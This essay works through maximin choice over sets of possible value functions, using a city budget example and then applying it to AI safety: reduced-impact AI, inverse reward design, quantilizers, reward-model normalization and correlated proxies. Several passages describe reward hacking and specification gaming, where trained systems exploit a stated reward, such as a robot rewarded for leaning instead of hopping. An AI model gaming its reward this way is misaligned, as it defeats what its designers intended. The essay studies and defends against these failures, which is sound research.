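with an infimum in place of the minimum if the set has no lowest value. Suppose someone thinks that an even chance of $10,000 or nothing could be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 to them. They would pay at most $3,500 for it. In the earlier example, the coin toss is worth $25, so the planner takes the $36 no matter how anyone scales v and w.

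The theory's main purpose is to explain the certainty effect, people's tendency to favour outcomes that carry no risk. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80 per cent of 95 people preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When the experimenters divided both chances by four, to 25 per cent for 3,000 pounds and 20 per cent for 4,000, many of the same people switched to the larger prize, which no single utility function can explain.

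Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce it with a set of two functions. One function gives the 80 per cent chance of 4,000 a value of about 2,904, less than the sure 3,000. For the two smaller chances, the other function gives the lower values, about 535 for the chance of 4,000 and 530 for the chance of 3,000. The explanation depends on the binding member changing from one gamble to another.

They also derive the rule from incomplete preferences. Suppose a person can't rank some gambles, but ranks the others in a way that satisfies the usual axioms. When forced to choose, the person takes a sure amount over any gamble they can't compare with it. Only one complete ranking follows this principle, and it values each gamble at its smallest certainty equivalent over the set of functions that described the incomplete preferences.

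Maccheroni's earlier axioms support a minimum of raw expected utilities. Under one of them, mixing each of two gambles with the best possible outcome, in the same proportion, must not change which gamble the person prefers. A set satisfies this axiom if all its members give the best outcome the same score, because the mixing then changes every score in the same way. But members can still give a sure amount different scores, so taking the minimum of raw expected utilities can't explain the certainty effect.

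Analysts can use either the worst-case utility or the worst-case certainty equivalent. Armbruster and Delage's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* gives workable formulations for both.

### Zero at the status quo

Certainty equivalents need a scale of sure amounts that every member understands, and a city budget or an AI system's effect on the world may not have one. One proposal for AI systems fixes only the zero. It aims for a reduced-impact AI, which changes the world only in ways that are bad under none of the utility functions in a set. The status quo is what would happen if the system shut down, and every function gives it an expected score of 0. The system then follows the rule

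max over π ( min over v in V of E[v(X) | O; π] ),

where π is the system's policy, X is the outcome, V is the value set and O stands for the facts about the world that the designers supply.

Because shutting down is always possible and always scores 0, the best guaranteed score is at least 0. The chosen policy therefore can't give any member a lower expected score than shutting down would. The facts in O matter because the guarantee is about averages. A system that didn't know which of two possible worlds it was in could favour one member in the first and another in the second. Both members would score above 0 on average, but one of them would score below 0 in the actual world.

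If the set contains both v and −v, any policy that raises the expected score under one lowers it under the other by the same amount. No policy can then have a guaranteed value above 0, so under this rule the system can do no better than shut down.

The city can also get stuck with a less odd set. Suppose last year's budget was (6, 4, 0), and the city will repeat it if nobody acts. Moving one unit from health to schools lowers the score from A by 0.8 and raises the score from B by 0.8. Any move of this kind changes the two scores by equal and opposite amounts, so the city repeats last year's budget.

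*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) contains a similar result about a robot that is unsure what its designer wanted. The robot samples many possible lists of reward weights and picks the route whose lowest reward across those lists is highest. If the designer describes one route with zeros for all its features, the robot picks that route unless another is better under every list. These zeros are usually arbitrary, so the paper concludes that "Rewards need a reference point".

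If last year's budget was (4, 4, 2), the city can improve on it, because A, B and C all give no weight to parks. When budgets are scored by their gain over last year's, the maximin choice is (4.46, 5.54, 0), which gains 0.77 under both A and C. Adding 5 to C no longer changes the choice, because it also adds 5 to the score of last year's budget. But doubling C still moves the choice, to (4.89, 5.11, 0).

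A member that is hard to raise above zero can therefore draw most of the resources. If C's weight on schools were 0.1, the city would choose (3.78, 6.22, 0). Schools would get all the money taken from parks and some of the health money, but the gain under both A and C would be only 0.22. Setting zero at the status quo keeps the school budget below 6.5 however small C's weight becomes, because above that, the new budget would score lower under A than last year's. If zero were set at no spending instead, the city would give all ten units to schools at a weight of 0.1, and the budget would score 2 under A, compared with 4.8 for last year's.

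The zero point is a forecast, and for an AI system it may be difficult to make, because the outcome of a shutdown depends on what people would do next, which might include building another AI.

### A kink at the status quo

Setting the zero at the status quo also makes gains and losses look different, even when every member treats them alike. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) shows this with a model called Cautious Utility, which extends the smallest certainty equivalent from money to bundles of money and goods.

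In the leading example, a person doesn't know whether a mug is worth $1 or $2. If an option changes the person's money by x₁ and their mugs by x₂, its score is x₁ + x₂ under the first member of the set and x₁ + 2x₂ under the second. Buying a mug at price p scores 1 − p under the first and 2 − p under the second. The lower score is 1 − p, so the person pays at most $1. Selling a mug at price p scores p − 1 under the first and p − 2 under the second. The lower score is p − 2, so the person accepts no less than $2.

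Economists often explain this gap between buying and selling prices, called the endowment effect, by assuming that people weigh losses more than equal gains. Here the same caution produces both prices, because a buyer's worst case is a mug worth little and a seller's worst case is a mug worth a lot.

With no change in money, the value of gaining m mugs (or losing them, if m is negative) is

V(m) = min(m, 2m), which is m when m ≥ 0 and 2m when m < 0.

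The graph has a slope of 1 for gains and 2 for losses, with a kink at the status quo. For any two rates r and R, with r smaller than R, the slope is r for gains and R for losses. If the person knows the rate, the kink disappears.

The kink is at the status quo because the two members give the same score there. If the planner added 5 to the second function and compared raw scores, the value would be min(m, 2m + 5), and the kink would move to a loss of five mugs. The owner of one mug would then sell it for $1. Cautious Utility prevents this by setting every function to 0 at the status quo and then comparing amounts of money.

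Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues review evidence that the endowment effect is weaker for familiar goods and for goods whose market value people know, which fits their model. In the 2024 *Econometrica* version of their paper, they stress that the endowment effect in the model is unrelated to people's dislike of even bets. In the mug example, an even chance of gaining or losing one mug has an expected score of 0 under both members, so the person is indifferent to the bet but still won't sell a mug for less than $2.

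### Choosing the unit

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use money as the common unit to avoid comparing raw utilities, "for which normalizations matter". But somebody still has to choose the unit. The city's features are all amounts of public spending, so the city would have to choose one feature and measure the others in terms of it.

Suppose the set contains only A and B, and the planner measures each budget by the amount of health spending that would be equally good. A budget (x₁, x₂, 0) is then worth x₁ + 0.2x₂ under A and x₁ + 5x₂ under B. The value under A is never larger, so the city maximizes it and puts all ten units into health. If the planner measures budgets in school spending instead, they are worth 5x₁ + x₂ under A and 0.2x₁ + x₂ under B. Now the value under B is never larger, so all ten units go to schools.

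Doubt about the exchange rate counts against everything except the unit of measurement. This may be reasonable when the unit is cash, which the person can keep, but it gives the city no reason to choose health over schools. C can't be used in the first comparison because it puts no weight on health, so no amount of health spending would match the value of a school under C.

### Is any convention better supported?

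For gambles over money, the smallest certainty equivalent has the strongest case. It gives the same answer whatever scale and zero point are chosen for each function, and it follows from a clear principle about what to do when in doubt. But part of that case is descriptive, and the fact that many people favour certainty doesn't show that a city should.

Outside that setting, putting the zero at the status quo helps less. An option's lowest score is at least 0 exactly when every member scores it at least as high as the status quo. Rescaling a member can't change this, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign of a score. Planners who disagree about scale will therefore still agree on which options meet this condition. Scale affects only the choice among those options.

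The status quo may not be the best zero in practice. *Inverse Reward Design* compared three zeros in small simulated worlds where the robot met lava that its designer hadn't planned for. The first was the robot's starting position, which tends to keep an uncertain robot where it is. The second was the average of the features the robot would have met in training, and the third adjusted for the total reward available. The training average worked best. The paper attributes this to the test worlds resembling the training ones, so that the robot could usually find a familiar route, and suggests that the best choice will vary with the situation.

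The problem is pressing for language models because developers train reward models on comparisons between responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that such comparisons determine neither the level nor the scale of the rewards when the reward model also estimates how much judgements vary. As a remedy, it proposes collecting extra judgements about individual responses. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) gives people an outside option alongside the responses and sets its reward to 0. A positive reward then means that people tend to prefer the response to the outside option, so the outside option serves as a zero point much like the status quo.

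In *MPO*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) call normalization "particularly crucial" for maximin training. If one reward model scores every response lower than the others do, the trained language model will depend largely on that reward model. Other researchers subtract the lowest reward, or standardize by the mean and standard deviation. Wang and colleagues subtract a kind of average of the rewards for the original language model's responses, after which no reward model can score every response lower than another does. This sets the zero point but not the scale, so doubling one reward model's scores still doubles the gaps between them.

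How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the way developers anchor and scale rewards can substantially affect how stable training is and how well a model handles unfamiliar inputs. But *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) got similar results when it replaced its own method, which scores each response against others in the same batch, with 0–1 scaling. That experiment covered only two pairs of goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, and both methods put the goals on a common scale, so it is weak evidence that comparing raw rewards is safe.

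When a reward is learned from comparisons, its scale reflects how consistently people choose. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, which Wang and colleagues use, the gap between two rewards determines how often people choose the better response. If they choose it three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1, and doubling the gap squares the odds to 9 to 1, or nine times in ten. People may agree almost unanimously about a trivial difference in wording and split evenly over a serious question of safety, so a maximin rule that relies on this scale treats agreement as importance.

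## How does the shape of the set change what gets chosen?

A planner who has settled the scale and the zero point still has to decide how errors in the weights can combine. If each weight could be off by up to 0.1, the planner must specify whether all of them could be off by that much at once, because this can change the decision.

### From errors to penalties

Suppose the planner has a best estimate of the weights, ŵ, and believes that the true weights are ŵ + e, where e is a list of errors, one for each feature. The value set then contains the estimate plus every list of errors in some set E. The option x scores ŵ·x + e·x, so its guaranteed value is

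W(x) = ŵ·x − P(x), where P(x) = max over e in E of (−e·x).

The penalty P(x) is the most that errors could lower the option's estimated score. The planner maximizes the estimate minus the penalty, and the shape of E affects only the penalty. For now, let x list changes from the status quo, so that its entries can be negative and doing nothing has no penalty.

The simplest shape is a box, in which each error can lie anywhere between −r and r regardless of the others. An opponent would turn every error against the option, making a weight too high in the estimate if the feature increases and too low if it decreases. Every feature that changes therefore adds to the penalty:

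P(x) = r(|x₁| + … + |x_d|).

A budget set keeps the limit r on each error but assumes that at most Γ of the weights are wrong. "Budget" here means the number of errors allowed, not the city's money. The opponent would put the errors on the features that change most, so the penalty is r times the sum of the Γ largest changes. *When Is Two-Stage Sample Robust Optimization Asymptotically Optimal?* (2026) describes the convex version of this set as the overlap of a box with a shape that limits the total size of the errors. The convex version gives the same penalty because it only adds mixtures of points already in the set.

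An ellipsoid limits the combined length of the errors. In the simplest case it is a ball of radius ρ, which contains every e with √(e₁² + … + e_d²) ≤ ρ. The most harmful errors point directly against the option and are largest where the option changes most. The penalty is ρ times the length of x:

P(x) = ρ√(x₁² + … + x_d²).

In an example with 25 features, the box allows an error of up to 0.1 in each, the budget set allows five such errors, and the ball has a radius of 0.2.

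| Option | Box | Budget of five errors | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 25 features by 1 unit each | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Change 5 features by 5 units each | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Change 1 feature by 25 units | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

All three options change 25 units in total, so the box gives them the same penalty. The other two sets favour the option that spreads its changes over many features. The ball's penalty in the last row is high because a ball of radius 0.2 lets a single weight be off by 0.2, twice the limit in the box. Allowing only errors that lie in both the ball and the box lowers that penalty to 2.5 and leaves the ball's penalties for the other two options unchanged.

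Conversely, any convex penalty that doubles when the option doubles comes from some closed, bounded and convex set of errors. A planner who subtracts such a penalty from a score, even if only to discourage large changes, has therefore implicitly chosen a set of possible values.

### Three shapes, three budgets

Suppose the city replaces A and B with a single estimate from a survey, (0.6, 0.55, 0.5), and thinks each weight could be off by up to 0.2. The zero point is spending nothing, and the city has its usual ten units.

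| Set of errors | Maximin choice | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Box | (10, 0, 0) | 4 |
| At most one error | (3.33, 3.33, 3.33) | 4.83 |
| Ball of radius 0.2 | (4.88, 3.33, 1.79) | 4.42 |

With the box, the worst case for every budget is that all three estimates are 0.2 too high. The penalty is 2 however the city divides the ten units, so it doesn't affect the division. The city puts everything into health, just as it would if it ignored the errors.

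If at most one weight can be wrong, the penalty is 0.2 times the largest of the three amounts, which is smallest when the money is split equally. Starting from that split, moving a unit to health, half from schools and half from parks, would raise the estimated score by 0.075 but add 0.2 to the penalty. The ball gives a compromise in which health gets the most money but parks still get some.

Suppose a second survey raises the estimate for schools from 0.55 to 0.61, just above health. With the box, all ten units move from health to schools. With at most one error, the equal split changes to (5, 5, 0), which leaves parks with nothing. With the ball, the amount for schools rises from 3.33 to 4.61, and all three features keep some money. Every point on the surface of a ball is an extreme point, so the worst-case weights can change slightly when the budget does, whereas in a set with flat sides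 they have to jump from one corner to another.

### Soyster's box and the reply

Soyster's model in effect used a box, protecting the plan against every uncertain number being at its worst at once. According to *A Parametrized Complexity View on Robust Scheduling with Budgeted Uncertainty* (2026), planning for a corner of the box is usually considered overly conservative. Such a corner can be very unlikely. If each of 25 independent errors is equally likely to help or hurt the plan, the probability that all 25 hurt it is 1/2²⁵, or about 3 in 100 million.

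In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed the budget set. They tested it on the problem of choosing the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit, when each item's weight could differ from its listed weight by up to 10 per cent. A planner who trusted the listed weights could load items worth 5,592. Protecting against errors in all the weights cut this by 5.5 per cent, to 5,283. Protecting against about 37 errors cut it by only 1.5 per cent, to 5,506, and still kept the chance of overloading below 0.6 per cent.

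The gain can be much larger. The investor with 199 risky assets earned only 5 per cent when guarding against the whole box. If the investor accepts a 0.5 per cent chance of falling short of the promised return, and the assets' errors are independent with an average of zero, guarding against the overlap of the box with a suitable ball allows a promised return of 12 per cent. Guarding against a budget of about 46 errors allows 10.1 per cent. In a million simulated outcomes, with a coin toss putting each asset at the top or bottom of its range, the return fell short about a tenth as often as the investor had allowed with the ball, and about a fiftieth as often with the budget.

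Coverage is enough for these guarantees, but a planner who knows something about how errors arise can sometimes do without it. Suppose all 25 weights are off by exactly 0.1, each in a random direction. The list of errors then has length 0.5, so it always lies outside the ball of radius 0.2. Yet the option that changes each feature by one unit loses more than the ball's penalty of 1.0 only if at least 18 of the 25 errors count against it, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. The budget of five errors also never includes the true weights, and the loss exceeds its penalty of 0.5 about 11 per cent of the time.

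That knowledge is much harder to get for values than for the weights of parcels. If the city surveys only people who came to a public meeting, or words every question in the same flattering way, one mistake could inflate all 25 weights together. If the errors always shared a direction, the option would lose the full 2.5 half the time, five times the penalty from the budget set. The box, which looks wasteful when errors are independent, would then look sensible.

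Convenience also influences the choice of shape. *Robust Optimization for Green Ammonia Production* (2026), which plans a plant powered by uncertain wind and sun, uses an ellipsoid combined with a box. It says a budget set would probably be better if the model included decisions to shut the plant down, because budget sets keep the problem linear, while an ellipsoid would make it much slower to solve. That is a reasonable way to choose a set for a chemical plant, but if a value set were chosen the same way, solver speed would partly determine how much the city spends on parks.

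Data could in principle settle which shape to use, but *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that, after more than 20 years of work on budget sets, how to construct them from data in a principled way is still largely unknown. Experiments suggest that a box is not always the safest choice in practice. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025) compared several shapes on a problem where low values are better. The box gave the lowest average values but significantly higher maximum values than the ellipsoid, even though the reason for using a box is to guard against bad outcomes.

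### A bound on average error

A planner may have only a record of what people ordinarily do and a rough estimate of how good each action is, with no list of features and weights. The estimates may be accurate for ordinary actions taken together but badly wrong for a few of them. MIRI gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash.

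Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, worked out what the maximin rule recommends in this case. Write g(a) for the estimated value of an action, f(a) for its true value, and γ(a) for the probability that an ordinary person would take it. The value set contains every f whose average error under ordinary behaviour is at most k:

Σ γ(a)|g(a) − f(a)| ≤ k.

(One could instead require f to correlate with g, which gives a different set.) The system chooses its action by lottery, taking action a with probability p(a). An opponent who wants a low score has no reason to make any action better than its estimate. Lowering the value of action a by one unit uses up γ(a) of the allowance k and lowers the system's expected score by p(a). The opponent therefore does the most damage by putting the entire error on the action with the highest ratio of p(a) to γ(a), and the penalty is

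k × max over a of p(a)/γ(a).

To keep the penalty down, the system has to avoid making any action much more likely than it is in ordinary behaviour. Suppose no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as usual. The system then does best by raising the actions with the highest estimates to this limit until the probabilities add up to one, which amounts to picking at random from the top fraction q of ordinary behaviour. Taylor calls such a system a quantilizer. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q shrinks towards zero it comes closer to always taking the action with the highest estimate.

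For example, suppose there are 100 equally common actions with estimated values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 10, and the average error is at most 0.05. The errors then add up to at most 5, and the opponent can put all of that error on one action.

| Policy | Average estimate | Penalty | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single action | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Random pick from the top 5 | 9.8 | 1 | 8.8 |
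| Random pick from the top 10 | 9.55 | 0.5 | 9.05 |
| Random pick from the top 50 | 7.55 | 0.1 | 7.45 |
| Random pick from all 100 | 5.05 | 0.05 | 5 |

No policy can guarantee more than 9.05, because the value set includes a function under which no action is worth more than that. This function lowers the value of each of the top ten actions to 9.05 and leaves the other values unchanged. The reductions run from 0.95 for the best action to 0.05 for the tenth and add up to 5, so the function is in the set.

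This function is u\*, the member that an opponent who had to move first would choose, and it is a mixture of ten extreme points. In each of them, one of the top actions is a trap worth 5 less than its estimate. All ten give the random pick the same score, 9.05, so the edge of the set still determines the choice. The system spreads its choices even though the rule is still a strict minimum, because relying more on any one action would lower the score further if that action were the trap.

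The lottery is essential because a system that picked one of the top ten actions without it could lose 5 on that action, even though each is worth 9.05 under u\*.

The size of the pool depends on how far the planner trusts the estimates. If the average error could be as high as 0.2, the best pool would be the top 20 actions, with a guaranteed value of 8.05. The action with the highest estimate, chosen alone, could be worth as little as −10. Taylor also let the system do nothing, at a value of 0. In this example, it would do so if the average error could exceed 5.05, the average estimate across ordinary actions.

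A guarantee for one decision weakens quickly over many decisions. A system that picks from the top tenth of actions each day can make some pairs of actions 100 times as likely as usual over two days, and some sequences a million times as likely over six. Picking once from the top tenth of whole sequences would keep the factor at 10, but the system would have to plan all six days together. The difference matters if the harm comes from a combination of actions. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share each minute while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and later runs the record as software. A long enough series of trades could form a dangerous program, even though each trade was ordinary on its own.

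*Quantilization*, a reference page on the AI and rationality forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Hidden benefits

Taylor's bound limits the average size of the errors, so an unexpected benefit from one action can't offset an unexpected harm from another. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without that protection. It splits the true value of an action into the stated reward and a hidden reward, which covers everything the designer cares about but left out. People's demonstrations show that the hidden reward of ordinary behaviour averages at least −k. We can infer little about any particular action from this average alone, because a large hidden benefit from one action could mask a large hidden harm from another.

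Carey proves that the best policy depends on what the planner assumes about the extremes of the hidden reward. With the same 100 actions and k = 0.05, the results are:

| Assumption about the hidden reward | Best policy | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Random pick from the top 10 | 9.05 |
| Never above 2 | Random pick from the top 64 | 5.65 |
| Never below −2, with no upper limit | Best single action | 8 |
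| No limit either way | Imitate ordinary behaviour | 5 |

The first row repeats Taylor's answer. In the second row, each of the 90 actions outside the top ten could have a hidden benefit of 2, or 180 in total. The top ten could then have hidden harms of 185 in total without pulling the average below −0.05, so a random pick from them would guarantee only 9.55 − 18.5 = −8.95. A larger pool leaves fewer actions outside it that could have such benefits.

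In the third row, a single large benefit elsewhere can mask a cost of 2 on every action. Spreading out over several actions no longer reduces the penalty, so the system may as well take the action with the highest estimate. In the last row, a large enough benefit can mask a cost of any size, so any departure from ordinary behaviour could be disastrous. The recommendations range from pure optimization to pure imitation, even though the estimates and the bound on the average are the same in all four rows.

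Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games where the stated reward differed from real performance. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward, but the stated reward measured how far it leaned. Systems trained to maximize the stated reward exploited it in all three games and performed badly, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer that copied the top 1 per cent of demonstrations also did substantially better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only one in which the hidden reward had an upper limit and the theory therefore favoured quantilizers. Carey points out that the trained systems only approximated true quantilizers, so these experiments are a weak test of the theory.

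### Robust by one set, fragile by another

In the city's survey example, the equal split is the robust choice if at most one weight can be wrong. If all three can be wrong at once, as the box allows, the equal split guarantees only 3.5, which is its estimated score of 5.5 minus a penalty of 2. The budget (10, 0, 0), which the city would choose if it ignored errors, guarantees 4. So a planner who prepares for one error could do worse when all three weights are wrong than a planner who ignores errors.

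Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2020), in *Worst-Case Sensitivity*, warned that a solution chosen to be robust over one set can be less robust than the ordinary optimum when judged by another. In *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) gave the example of a shop that must order stock before it knows the demand. Each unit costs 2 and sells for 10, unsold units are worthless, and the shop loses a further 4 for each unit of demand it can't meet. Demand is usually low but occasionally very high. The shop is uncertain about the probabilities of different levels of demand, and the robust order is the one with the lowest worst-case expected cost over a set of possible probabilities.

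If the shop trusts its data, it orders 24 units. With one common set, based on a statistical distance called chi-squared, it orders 44. With another, which caps how much more likely any outcome can become, it orders 18. The orders of 44 and 18 are each robust by the standard of the set that produced them.

The orders differ because the two sets impose different penalties. When the chi-squared set is small, its penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the shop's costs. The shop's largest losses come from running out of stock when demand is high, so a larger order reduces the standard deviation. With a small cap, the opponent makes every outcome slightly more likely except the best one, which must become less likely to keep the total probability at one. The penalty is then proportional to the gap between the average cost and the lowest possible cost. A smaller order narrows this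 gap by making the shop's best days less profitable, but it also increases the losses from unmet demand. By the chi-squared standard, the order of 18 is less robust than the 24 the shop would have ordered without any robust method.

The larger order isn't obviously wise either. It lowers the standard deviation measure from 211 to 186 but cuts the shop's expected profit from 13.2 to 3.3.

Sets don't always conflict this sharply. When Gotoh and colleagues built portfolios from 30 industry stock indices, guarding against one set of errors also made the portfolios less sensitive to another, though by less than using the matching set would have. They recommend starting with the ordinary optimum, finding out which errors would hurt it most, and choosing a set whose penalty targets those errors. The shop can do this by looking at a chart of its costs. A city that doubts its own values has no record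 of the true scores of past budgets, so it has to judge which errors to guard against.

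## Are the edges of a value set its least grounded part?

The extreme points of a value set decide the maximin choice, so it matters how the planner arrived at them. Planners draw different parts of the edge in different ways, so they know less about only some parts of it than about the middle of the set.

### Edges drawn by answers

Suppose the city starts with all non-negative weights that add up to one, and a resident says they prefer budget x to budget y. The weights u fit this answer only if u·(x − y) ≥ 0. The weights that score the two budgets equally form a plane, and the answer removes all weights on the side where y scores higher.

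An edge of this kind is based on evidence, but the evidence is weakest at the edge. A resident whose weights lay exactly on the plane would be indifferent and could have given either answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a resident whose weights lay just beyond the plane would still have given the recorded answer almost half the time. The planner therefore deletes all the weights beyond the plane even though the answer, which is strong evidence against the distant ones, is almost no evidence against those close to it.

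Wrong answers can also contradict right ones, so that no utility function fits them all and the set is empty. Wu and colleagues assume this doesn't happen and refer to other work for remedies. A wrong answer that contradicts no other answer is worse, because it can remove the true weights from the set without anyone noticing.

Few corners depend on answers alone. In the earlier triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the residents' answer about health and schools determined only the side between the last two. The other two sides come from the assumption that no weight is negative. They meet at (1, 0, 0), so that corner doesn't depend on the answer.

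With ten features, a corner of such a set is a point where at least nine inequalities hold exactly, so a corner determined by answers alone needs at least nine of them. With twenty features, it needs at least nineteen. The ten or so answers from a typical survey can produce at most ten such corners with ten features and none with twenty.

But an edge can be well grounded even when no answers support it. For example, hardly anyone thinks that more health care would make a city worse if everything else stayed the same.

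### Edges drawn by assumptions

Other assumptions are less secure. Wu and colleagues keep only utility functions with a property called multivariate risk aversion. For the city, this means residents must prefer a coin flip that makes either health care or schools good and the other bad to a coin flip that makes both good or both bad. Wu and colleagues adopt the property because it is common in the literature. It may well be true of most people, but no one has asked these residents whether it is true of them.

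A limit on how steeply scores can rise is harder to judge, because few people have intuitions about it. Haskell and colleagues impose such a limit because, without it, any positive multiple of an acceptable function would also be acceptable, and the worst-case score might have no lower bound. They can set the limit's size arbitrarily, because changing it only rescales every worst-case score.

The size does matter once the planner also fixes both ends of the scale. Suppose no money for schools scores 0, ten units score 1, and the city knows only that more is better. It can take nine units for certain, or a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of ten units and a 40 per cent chance of nothing. The gamble has an expected score of 0.6 under every member of the set. The nine units could score close to 0, because almost all the benefit might come from the tenth.

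If the score can rise by at most 0.2 per unit, nine units must score at least 0.8, and the city takes them. If it can rise by 0.5 per unit, they might score only 0.5, and the city gambles. The choice depends on a technical constant, even though the city could have asked residents whether they preferred the nine units or the gamble.

Wu and Xu set the whole edge with one number, a radius. They start from a best guess at the person's utility function and include every function within that distance of it. (For curves that start and end at the same heights, the distance is the area between them.) The radius reflects how much the planner trusts the guess, and it need not depend on any answers the person has given.

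### Confidence regions

Statistical methods can set the entire edge from data. Suppose residents rate the value of a unit of spending on each feature, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5. An average of n independent ratings then has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The city collects 100 ratings for health but only four for parks, and both average 0.6. With a margin of two standard errors, the weight on health lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and the weight on parks between 0.1 and 1.1. The range for parks, where the city has less data, is five times as wide as the range for health.

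If the city uses an ellipse with these margins and ignores schools, the guaranteed value is

W(x) = 0.6(x₁ + x₃) − 2√(0.05²x₁² + 0.25²x₃²).

The maximin choice is (9.62, 0, 0.38). It divides the money 100 to 4, in proportion to the number of ratings, even though residents value the two features equally as far as anyone can tell. If the average for parks were 0.7, higher than the average for health, parks would still get only 0.77 units.

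This is partly reasonable, because the city doesn't know what parks are worth and the rule keeps it from risking much on four ratings. Another 96 ratings with the same average would raise the parks budget to 5. But if the city learns the value of parks only by funding them, it may never collect those ratings.

Suppose nobody ran a survey, and a councillor wrote down 0.6 for both features, give or take 0.1 for health and 0.5 for parks. The set and the budget would be the same as before. But if the councillor had written a margin of 0.2 for parks, parks would have received 2 units instead of 0.38. The rule's caution about parks is arbitrary unless the margins reflect how uncertain the estimates actually are.

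Even with an honest survey, the number of standard errors to allow depends on the confidence level, which is chosen by convention. In the version where parks average 0.7, halving both margins raises the parks budget from 0.77 to 1.20.

If no one had rated parks, the data would put no limit on their weight, and any spending on them could be disastrous in the worst case. AI systems often face this problem because their training data cover only some of the things they could do.

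### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the observation that reward designers usually picture an ordinary range of behaviour and pick a reward that tracks the goal within it. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes, because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally.

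They make this precise with a reference policy (their "base policy"), such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy yields less true reward than following the reference policy.

Defining the set by correlation allows the proxy to be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in situations the reference policy rarely or never reaches. Some earlier work instead assumed that the proxy is never wrong by more than a constant, which makes the set a box. Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases the proxy's error has no such limit in some situations.

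Their remedy is occupancy-regularized policy optimization, or ORPO. Let q(z) be how often the reference policy produces a combination z of situation and action, and p(z) how often the new policy does. The distance between the two policies is

χ² = Σ p(z)²/q(z) − 1,

which is zero if they behave identically. ORPO maximizes the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². With the right multiple, this gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward.

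In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use the definition to build a value set containing every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. They then look for the policy with the highest worst-case score across the set.

### The worst-case reward

First put all the reward functions on one scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the reference policy's behaviour. The fixed average and standard deviation don't affect which policy is best. Write P for the standardized proxy. Every reward function in the set then has the form

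R = rP + √(1 − r²) N,

where N also has average 0 and standard deviation 1, and is uncorrelated with P. N stands for everything that the proxy misses, and an opponent can choose it freely within those limits.

Let g be the new policy's average proxy reward. Its average score under R is rg plus √(1 − r²) times its average of N. To make that average low, the opponent should make N low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy, which means where the ratio L = p/q is high. But N must average zero and be uncorrelated with P, so the opponent can use only the part of L that is left after subtracting its average, 1, and the part that varies with the proxy, gP. The remainder, L − 1 − gP, has a standard deviation of √(χ² − g²) under the reference policy. The opponent does the most damage by setting N to minus this remainder, divided by its standard deviation. The worst-case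 reward is therefore

R\* = rP − √(1 − r²) (L − 1 − gP) / √(χ² − g²),

and the policy's guaranteed value is

W = rg − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²).

Liu and colleagues derive the same objective with Lagrange multipliers. They also have to show that the solution is a true minimum, because their set isn't convex. Any mixture of two different members has a standard deviation below 1 over the reference policy's behaviour, so it falls outside the set. Every member of the set lies on its edge, and once the scale is fixed, r alone determines where that edge is.

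The objective resembles ORPO's but differs in two ways. First, dividing W by r shows that its penalty has a strength of √(1 − r²)/r relative to the proxy, compared with √(1 − r²) for ORPO. The two strengths are close at r = 0.9 (0.48 and 0.44) but far apart at r = 0.3 (3.18 and 0.95), and ORPO's can never exceed 1 however poor the proxy is. Second, the objective subtracts g², which removes the penalty for shifting behaviour exactly in proportion to the proxy.

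The earlier example of 100 equally common actions, with estimated values from 0.1 to 10, shows how much depends on r. Guaranteed values are measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average.

| Policy | r = 0.9 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single action | −2.73 | −8.84 |
| Random pick from the top 10 | 0.29 | −1.98 |
| Random pick from the top 30 | 0.69 | −0.52 |
| Random pick from the top 50 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
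| Probabilities that rise evenly from zero for the worst action to double for the best | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Random pick from all 100 | 0 | 0 |

At r = 0.9, picking from the top 30 is the best of these options. At r = 0.3, it does worse than imitating the reference policy, and only the gentle shift in proportion to the proxy does better than imitation.

### Where the reference policy never goes

The ratio p/q grows without limit as q shrinks. If the reference policy takes an action once in a million times and the new policy takes it once in a hundred, that action adds 100 to χ². If the reference policy never takes it, the correlation does not restrict its reward, so the worst case is unlimited.

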